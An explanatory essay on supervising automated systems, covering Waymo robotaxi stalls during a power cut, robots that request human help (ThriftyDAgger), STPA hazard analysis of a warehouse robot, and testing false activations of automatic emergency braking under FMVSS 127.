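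According to SFCTA's account of a city hearing in March, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters heading to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. The surge in requests also slowed Waymo's answers on the hotline for emergency workers. A city official trying to get a car moved could therefore have to wait because of the same event that had stopped the car.

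Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Assuming each request took 42 seconds, 70 people could answer 100 a minute, but Waymo has not said how many assistants were working during the power cut. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a Senate inquiry, including Waymo, disclosed how often remote staff intervene. Without that number, a regulator can't calculate how large a surge a company could handle.

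*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary the law scholar Smith wrote soon after the event, suggests that poor management of the queue might have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests in the order they arrived could free a car that still had nowhere to go. It may be better to answer a car blocking an ambulance first, then the car at the front of the jam. Waymo told the city hearing that it had since created a system for prioritising problems.

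Waymo has also made two changes aimed at dark signals. A sudden rise in requests about them now alerts its staff, and the company can mark an area as blacked out so cars there ask less often. In the earlier example, cutting requests by 38% would have the same effect as hiring 60% more staff, and Waymo can make that cut in minutes. But the cars then cross more junctions without a human check, so marking an area is safe only if they already judge dark signals well. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, though Waymo has not said how many of them a person approved.

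These changes may not help with another kind of surge. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor asked for state-wide standards for major events and emergencies after Waymo cars were involved in gridlock on 4 July. An earthquake could be harder still, because it might both increase requests and cut the wireless links that carry them. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for such failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

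More staff would help only while the links work, so a car also needs a safe action to take when no answer comes. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, may not deserve to be classed as able to drive without a human fallback. A car that expects a three-minute wait could instead pull over before it reaches the junction.

### How a robot can decide when to ask

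Waymo's blackout change reduces requests in one known situation. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) offers a more general method. A robot learns a task by copying a person's demonstrations. It sends a request for help when its situation is unfamiliar or it is likely to fail, and the person then takes control.

To measure *novelty*, ThriftyDAgger trains several versions of the robot's control program on different samples of the demonstrations. In a familiar situation, the versions output similar actions. If their outputs vary widely, the demonstrations probably did not cover the situation, and the robot signals for help.

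*Risk* covers situations that are familiar but difficult. In the main experiment, a robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. A ring wedged against the cylinder's side may look familiar, but the robot may be unable to free it. A second program estimates the chance of completing the task from the current position, giving less weight to later success. The risk is one minus that estimate.

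The supervisor sets the share of moments at which the robot may ask for help. If that share is 1%, ThriftyDAgger sets each threshold so that only 1% of the robot's earlier readings exceeded it. The robot takes control back only when its risk reading falls below the median of its earlier risk readings and its proposed action is close to what the person is doing. This condition is stricter than the one for asking for help, which prevents control from passing rapidly back and forth.

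Frequent switches are expensive because the person has to work out what is happening each time. Hoque and colleagues define the total burden as

burden = number of interventions × (time lost in switching + length of each intervention)

If switching adds 20 steps to each intervention, ten interventions of five steps each take 250 steps in total, while two interventions of 25 steps each provide the same amount of help in 90.

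Ten people tested the method by supervising three simulated robots. Between requests, they played a card-matching game that demanded concentration. The comparison methods were SafeDAgger, which asks when it predicts that its action would differ from the person's, LazyDAgger, which also encourages longer interventions, and HG-DAgger, in which the person watches all three robots and decides when to step in. The average results were:

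| Method | Interventions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | No card game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, people completed 80% more tasks than with the next best method while interrupting their own work less. They also did better than when they watched the robots continuously, which fits Bainbridge's doubts about monitoring. However, the sample was small, with ten people aged 18 to 37. A simulated robot holding a ring can also wait safely while its supervisor finishes something else, unlike a car in a junction.

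The budget is also a target that can be exceeded. In the ring task, novelty caused a switch at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. Together these are nearly twice the 1% target, because each threshold has its own 1%. Even 1% is far too much for a large fleet. If 3,000 robots each made one decision a second, they would send 1,800 requests a minute at that rate. Keeping the total to 100 a minute would limit each robot to about one request every half hour.

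The thresholds are based on past experience, so a power cut may push every robot past its novelty threshold at once, just when staff have the least time to spare. Raising the thresholds as the queue grows would shorten the wait, but the robots would then act without approval in the situations least familiar to them. A better rule would compare the expected wait with the time the robot has left to act. If the answer would come too late, the robot should take a safe action that needs no approval while one is still available.

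### Who takes the blame

A supervisor who lacks the time or evidence to correct a machine may still be held responsible for what it does. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator with only limited control similarly takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

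One of Elish's cases is the Uber crash in Tempe. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The car's alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. The shortest average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' data is more than three times as long. But the operator was supposed to watch the road without waiting for an alarm, and was looking at a phone. Elish's argument does not clear the operator, but it shows why blaming the operator alone is inadequate, because Uber relied on one person to stay constantly attentive during a long, monotonous task, which is hard to do.

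A weak supervisor may still be worth having. Suppose a supervisor catches only a third of a machine's dangerous errors, about the rate in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment when the automation's reliability was constant. That removes a third of the harm if the machine stays the same. But if the company relies on the supervisor and accepts 50% more errors from the machine, the benefit disappears, because two thirds of 1.5 times the original errors still get through, which equals the original number. If it accepts more than that, people are less safe than they were with the original machine and no supervisor. A company should therefore show that its machine is acceptably safe before it counts on a person to catch the remaining errors.

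People are most useful in situations designers did not foresee. The Lion Air captain who landed safely the day before the crash had never heard of MCAS, but he had working controls and time to experiment with them. In Baltimore County, safety staff quickly rejected the false weapon alert, but their decision did not prevent the police response.

Responsibility should match what the supervisor could do, whatever their job title. An investigator can establish from the machine's records when the supervisor first had evidence of the problem, the last moment when an intervention would have worked, and how many other requests were waiting in between. If the interval was shorter than most trained people need, the fault lies mainly with whoever decided how much time to allow. Companies can run the same check before an accident by giving supervisors unannounced tests during ordinary shifts. Article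 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to intervene, and these tests would show whether they can do so in time.

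## Finding wrong triggers before and after deployment

A supervisor with seconds to act is a poor safeguard against a wrong trigger, so it is better to find the error earlier. An engineer can find some errors by reviewing the design and others in a trial where the trigger can't move anything. The rest appear only in service, so someone has to keep looking for them after deployment.

### Applying STPA to a warehouse robot

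Older methods of hazard analysis focus on things that break. *Fault tree analysis*, which Bell Laboratories developed in 1961 for the Minuteman missile, begins with an unwanted event and works back to the failures that could combine to cause it. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) reproduces an early example, in which a hot-water tank bursts if its relief valve sticks and its heater also fails to shut off. The method works well for parts such as valves, but software that correctly follows a flawed specification has not failed, so it has no natural place in the tree.

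In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, the analyst instead asks which commands could be dangerous and in what circumstances, whether or not anything breaks. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the work into four steps: name the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, list the unsafe control actions, and work out how each could happen.

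Suppose a warehouse robot carries shelves at 2 metres per second and stops when a classifier reports a person in its camera images. The main loss is an injury. The hazards include a robot moving too close to someone and a stationary robot blocking an escape route. In the control structure, a shift supervisor directs the robot's software, which commands the motors and brakes and receives information from the cameras and classifier. The software's *process model*, its picture of the situation, contains only "person" or "no person". MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, a set of lecture slides, notes that accidents often occur when a process model is wrong.

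An unsafe control action names the controller, the command, whether the controller gives it, and the context that makes this dangerous. There are four kinds, and each leads to a requirement:

| Kind | Unsafe control action | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software does not order a stop when a person is in the robot's path | Stop for anything in the path within 4.4 metres, unless it is known to be harmless |
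| Given when harmful | The software orders a stop while the robot is in a fire doorway during an evacuation | Do not enter a fire doorway until the far side is clear |
| Wrong time or order | The software orders the stop after the person is already too close | Start braking within half a second of the person coming into view |
| Too short or too long | The software ends the stop when the person crouches behind a pallet | Hold the stop until the cameras have seen the person leave, or a worker who can see the aisle resets it |

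For the first kind of unsafe action, the requirement in the table makes the robot stop for unidentified objects as well as people. The simplest way to write a requirement is to state the opposite of the unsafe action, which here gives "stop whenever a person is in the path". The software can't check that because it has only the classifier's output.

The distance of 4.4 metres is how far the robot and a person approaching it travel in total before the robot stops. The robot travels 1 metre in the half second before it brakes, and another metre while it brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The whole stop takes 1.5 seconds, in which a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.4 metres. An engineer who later added a one-second filter to reduce false stops would have to raise the distance to 8 metres.

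A rule against stopping in a fire doorway would conflict with the first requirement if someone stepped in front of the robot there. Keeping the robot out of the doorway until the far side is clear avoids most such cases, but not all, so staff should also be able to release the brakes and push it away.

In the last step, the analyst looks for causes. The classifier may have learned from pictures of people standing up and fail to recognise someone kneeling. A separate route-planning program may command the robot to move while the safety software commands it to stop. The software may also give the right command, but the wheels slide on a wet floor. Only some of these causes are faults, and a fault tree built from component failures could easily omit the classifier's failure to recognise a kneeling worker.

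### How STPA compares with older methods

Thomas found gaps like this in two published fault trees. One, for preventing aircraft collisions, left out the possibility that the air traffic controller doesn't notice a warning. He points out that fault tree analysis has no systematic way to find causes and no rule for when to stop looking. But Thomas helped develop STPA, and omissions in two trees don't show how often each method misses something.

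Leveson has often cited a comparison by the Electric Power Research Institute in which experts applied several hazard analysis methods to the same nuclear plant design. By her account, only STPA found the scenario behind an accident that had already happened there, unknown to the analysts. This is a good test because the analysts could not work backwards from the accident, but it covers only one accident.

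Controlled comparisons are smaller and give mixed results. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students apply fault trees, STPA, and failure mode and effects analysis, in which analysts consider how each part of a system could fail. The students found more kinds of software safety requirement with STPA, but beginners needed more time to use it. Sulaman and colleagues (2019) applied STPA and failure mode and effects analysis to a car's collision-avoidance system and got similar results from both. An experienced analyst may well think of a misspecified command while using a method designed to find component failures, but STPA has the advantage of requiring every analyst to look for one.

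STPA still depends on what the analyst can imagine. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal version of the last step, partly to help new practitioners who get stuck and to give reviewers a way to find gaps. Those aims imply that two teams can study the same robot and one can produce a less complete list than the other. STPA also gives no probabilities. An engineer can use it to identify that a classifier might miss kneeling workers, but someone still has to measure how often it does.

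### Hazards without a fault

The car industry has a separate standard for this problem, ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers hazards that arise when everything works as built but the specification is incomplete, or a sensor or algorithm isn't good enough for the situation. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in electronics and software.

Its central term, *triggering condition*, means a circumstance on the road that exposes a weakness in the system, which is different from a trigger. If a car brakes because its camera mistakes the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle, the shadow is the triggering condition.

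The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. When engineers know a scenario is hazardous, they can change the design or restrict where the system operates, then test the result. They can't write a test for a scenario nobody has thought of, so they have to search for unknown hazards by driving on varied roads, randomizing conditions in simulation, and studying reports from cars in service. They aim to shrink the set of unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable. Each discovery moves a scenario from unknown to known, so a growing list of known hazards early in development may be a good sign.

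Engineers can roughly estimate the chance that the next false activation will have a new cause. Suppose a test fleet has logged 200 false activations, ten of which had causes that occurred only once. A formula that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's puts the chance at about 10 in 200, or 5%. The estimate holds only for roads like those the fleet has driven on, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new cause will be.

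### What the US braking standard tests

Automatic emergency braking is a good test case because millions of cars have it, and people can be injured both when it brakes unnecessarily and when it fails to brake. The system uses radar, cameras or both to detect an imminent collision, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't brake hard enough. The US requirements for light vehicles are in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, usually known as FMVSS 127.

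The standard has two scenarios for false activation. In one, the car approaches a steel plate like those used to cover trenches during roadworks. The plate is 3.7 metres long, 2.4 metres wide and 25 millimetres thick, so a car can safely drive over it, but steel reflects radar strongly. In the other, the car drives between two stationary vehicles whose nearest front wheels are 4.5 metres apart. Both tests take place at 80 km/h, with and without the driver braking. The car passes if its system adds less than 0.25 g to the deceleration from any braking by the driver. A car that braked at 0.2 g for a second in every run would slow by about 7 km/h each time and still pass.

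The test conditions leave out many likely causes of false braking. Testers use a dry, nearly level road in daylight, without rain, fog or a low sun ahead. The car must not pass under a bridge, sign or gantry, and nothing except the test vehicles may be within 7.4 metres of its path.

The tests for missed activations are much broader. A car must avoid a stopped vehicle from any speed between 10 and 80 km/h without help from the driver, and from up to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes. It must also avoid pedestrians in daylight and in darkness. A carmaker could pass more of these tests by making the trigger more sensitive, and only the tests with the steel plate and the gap between two cars would limit how sensitive it could be. JD Supra, a legal news site, describes the two scenarios in NHTSA's original proposal as a baseline for telling real threats from harmless objects. The scenarios are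 reasonable for that purpose, but they don't measure how often a car will brake for no reason.

The standard still applies to most new vehicles from 1 September 2029, and to those from small manufacturers a year later. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving these dates to 2031 and 2032, though the headline of its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* suggests that the change has already been made. The agency allowed 60 days for comments and asked for data on false braking and its dangers.

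Carmakers and NHTSA emphasise different errors. The carmakers' association Auto Innovators sued in January 2025 to overturn the rule, and the court has put the case on hold (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The association argues that without substantial changes the standard will make cars behave unpredictably (Reuters, in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*). NHTSA's main reason for delay is that 2025 models struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. The two concerns are connected, because a car that must stop from 100 km/h has to start braking earlier, when the evidence of a collision is weaker.

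### Complaints, recalls and prevented crashes

Reports from the road describe circumstances that the two scenarios don't include. In 2019, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 554,000 Nissan Rogues after more than 800 reports of unneeded braking, including 14 crashes. Nissan said that certain railway crossings, bridges and low-hanging traffic lights could activate the system, and offered owners new software. In 2024, NHTSA expanded a similar investigation to about three million Hondas. Honda had suggested that some owners who complained did not understand the system's limits. That may be true, but a driver who has to know where the car might brake unnecessarily is making up for a gap in the car's specification.

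Heavy lorries, which FMVSS 127 does not cover, have the same problem. In May 2023, NHTSA began investigating about 250,000 Freightliners after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle, which in some cases brought the lorry to a complete stop in its lane. NHTSA had not reported any crashes when the trucking magazine Land Line covered the investigation in *NHTSA unveils automatic emergency braking proposal for light vehicles*. The investigation was still open in November 2026, according to the magazine's later report, *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*. Drivers had also told regulators about false braking caused by the shadow of an overpass and by guardrails on a curve.

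Eighteen complaints among 250,000 lorries is about one for every 14,000, but the actual rate of false braking could be higher or lower. Many drivers never file a complaint, and some who do may have missed a real hazard that the system braked for. Complaints are more useful for finding the causes of false braking than for estimating how often it happens.

The benefits are easier to measure. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found in 2017 that cars with collision warnings and automatic braking hit the vehicle in front about half as often as similar cars without them. In 2025 PARTS, a partnership of NHTSA and several carmakers, reported a 46% reduction in such crashes for cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for those from 2021 to 2023. The reduction in crashes with pedestrians was only 9%. None of these figures includes crashes in which a car braked needlessly and the car behind hit it.

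Most of these cars also predate any federal requirement. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) explains that 20 carmakers made a voluntary pledge in 2016, under which a system had to cut the car's speed by at least 10 mph in either a 12 mph or a 25 mph test, or by at least 5 mph in both. NHTSA projects that FMVSS 127, a much stricter standard, will save at least 360 lives a year. The crash data show that a modest trigger prevents many collisions, but not that a more sensitive one would be better overall.

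### How many clean hours are enough

Each run in the false-activation tests starts five seconds before the car would reach the plate or the gap, so a thousand clean runs would amount to less than an hour and a half of driving.

Suppose false activations occur independently at an average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To find the highest rate still consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

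e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / T, or about 3 / T

Showing that a car brakes falsely less than once in 10,000 hours therefore takes 30,000 hours of driving without a false activation, or 900,000 miles at an average of 30 mph. If there is one false activation during the test, the requirement rises to about 47,000 hours. Even if the track were typical of ordinary roads, the thousand clean runs on it would show only that the rate is below about two false activations an hour.

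Test driving that doesn't represent ordinary driving can miss false activations, however many hours it covers. Suppose a car is allowed one false activation per 10,000 hours of driving. If it brakes falsely once in every 100 hours of snow, and 1% of ordinary driving takes place in snow, snow alone uses up the whole allowance. Driving 30,000 hours in the desert without a false activation would not reveal this. The test hours have to include weather, roads, traffic and times of day in roughly the proportions that owners meet, or engineers have to test each condition separately and weight the results.

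Track tests are better than road tests for a known hazard that is rare on the road. If a car drives over steel plates 300 times without braking, engineers can be 95% confident that it brakes for fewer than 1% of plates like those tested. A test fleet might need months to encounter 300 plates on the road.

Whether one false activation in 10,000 hours is acceptable depends on how much harm it does. Americans have about 1.7 million police-reported rear-end crashes a year in roughly 3.2 trillion miles of driving. At 30 mph, that is about 0.16 crashes per 10,000 hours. A system that halves this rate prevents 0.08 crashes in the time it brakes falsely once, so it brakes falsely about 12 times for every crash it prevents. By the cost rule, this is worthwhile if the average false activation does less than a twelfth of the harm of a rear-end crash. That seems likely for a brief touch of the brakes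 on an empty road, but much less likely for a full stop in front of a lorry.

### Running a trigger silently

Engineers can collect these hours safely in a *silent trial*, also known as shadow mode. The software receives real sensor data and records when it would have acted, while the existing safeguards stay in control. Fifty warehouse robots working 16 hours a day each would accumulate 30,000 hours in 38 days.

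Someone then has to check each recorded activation against the video to see whether a person was there. Missed activations are harder to find because the trigger leaves no record of them. To find them, engineers need a second source of evidence, such as a laser scanner or a record of when workers pressed the stop button. In a car, that evidence is the driver braking hard when the silent trigger would have done nothing.

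Similarly, engineers can replay old recordings through the trigger. If they had run Mars Polar Lander's finished touchdown software on the recording from the 1997 leg test, the software could have registered a landing while the legs were still unfolding.

A silent trial shows when a trigger would act but not what the action would cause. A robot that stops may hold up the robots behind it, and the workers who come to check on it may set off more stops. Replaying voltage dips at a single data centre has the same limitation. So after the silent trial, it makes sense to connect the trigger on a few robots in one aisle, at low speed, before extending it to the rest.

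People also change their behavior once the machine acts on its triggers. When workers learn that the robots stop for them, some will step in front of one without looking, which makes missed activations more dangerous than they appeared in the silent trial.

### What overrides reveal

Once a trigger is connected, each override is evidence that it may be wrong. A useful log records what the sensors showed, what the trigger did, when and how the person intervened, and what happened next. It should also include cases where a person acted because the trigger did not fire.

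The pattern of overrides matters more than their total number. Suppose drivers press the accelerator to cancel automatic braking in 30 of 1,000 activations. If the 30 are spread over many roads, some of the drivers were probably mistaken. If 24 of them happened under the same bridge, the trigger very likely misfires at that bridge.

A lack of overrides is weaker evidence. The Warsaw crew never overrode the lock on their spoilers because they couldn't, and a startled driver may not react before a false activation is over. FMVSS 127 bars carmakers from giving most owners a control that switches the system off, with exceptions such as police cars and towing. The ban keeps drivers from giving up the protection after one annoying stop, but carmakers can no longer learn about a bad trigger from the number of owners who turn the system off. According to JD Supra, NHTSA's proposal included recording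 activations that cut a car's speed by more than 12 mph. The current rule does not require this.

A log also has to reach someone who can act on it. The Lion Air captain who landed safely the day before the crash left the stick shaker and the use of the cutout switches out of his written report, so the next crew had no maintenance log entry showing that a pilot had needed to disable the aircraft's automation. The flight recorder held the evidence, but nobody had a reason to read it until after the crash. An automatic report of the override could have kept the aircraft on the ground.

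### Repeating the analysis after a change

Evidence that a trigger works applies only to the version, settings and use in which it was gathered. In October 2021 Tesla sent a software update to about 11,700 cars whose owners were testing its driver-assistance features. After the update, a communication error between two chips in the car's computer could make the car misjudge the speed of other vehicles and brake unexpectedly. No amount of fault-free driving on the earlier software could have revealed this error. Drivers complained almost at once, and Tesla turned off automatic braking on affected cars within hours and then corrected the software. Its later recall notice covered every car with the update.

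A change of setting or purpose can have the same effect with no new code. Raising the warehouse robot's speed from 2 to 3 metres per second increases its stopping distance, including the distance an approaching person walks in that time, from 4.4 metres to about 7. If the owner moves it to a hospital, some people in its path will be lying on trolleys, a position the classifier may never have encountered. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* also recommends that analysts consider how controls degrade over time. For example, warehouse staff might start stacking pallets where they block the cameras' view.

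An engineer using STPA doesn't have to redo the whole analysis after every change. The control structure shows which commands depend on the altered part, so the engineer can recheck just the unsafe actions and requirements for those commands. The statistical evidence is harder to carry over because, strictly, the count of clean hours returns to zero. Replaying the recordings from the earlier 30,000 hours through the new version can recover much of that evidence in a few days if the sensors are the same. A person should review any recording for which the two versions produce different decisions, even if the new decision looks better.
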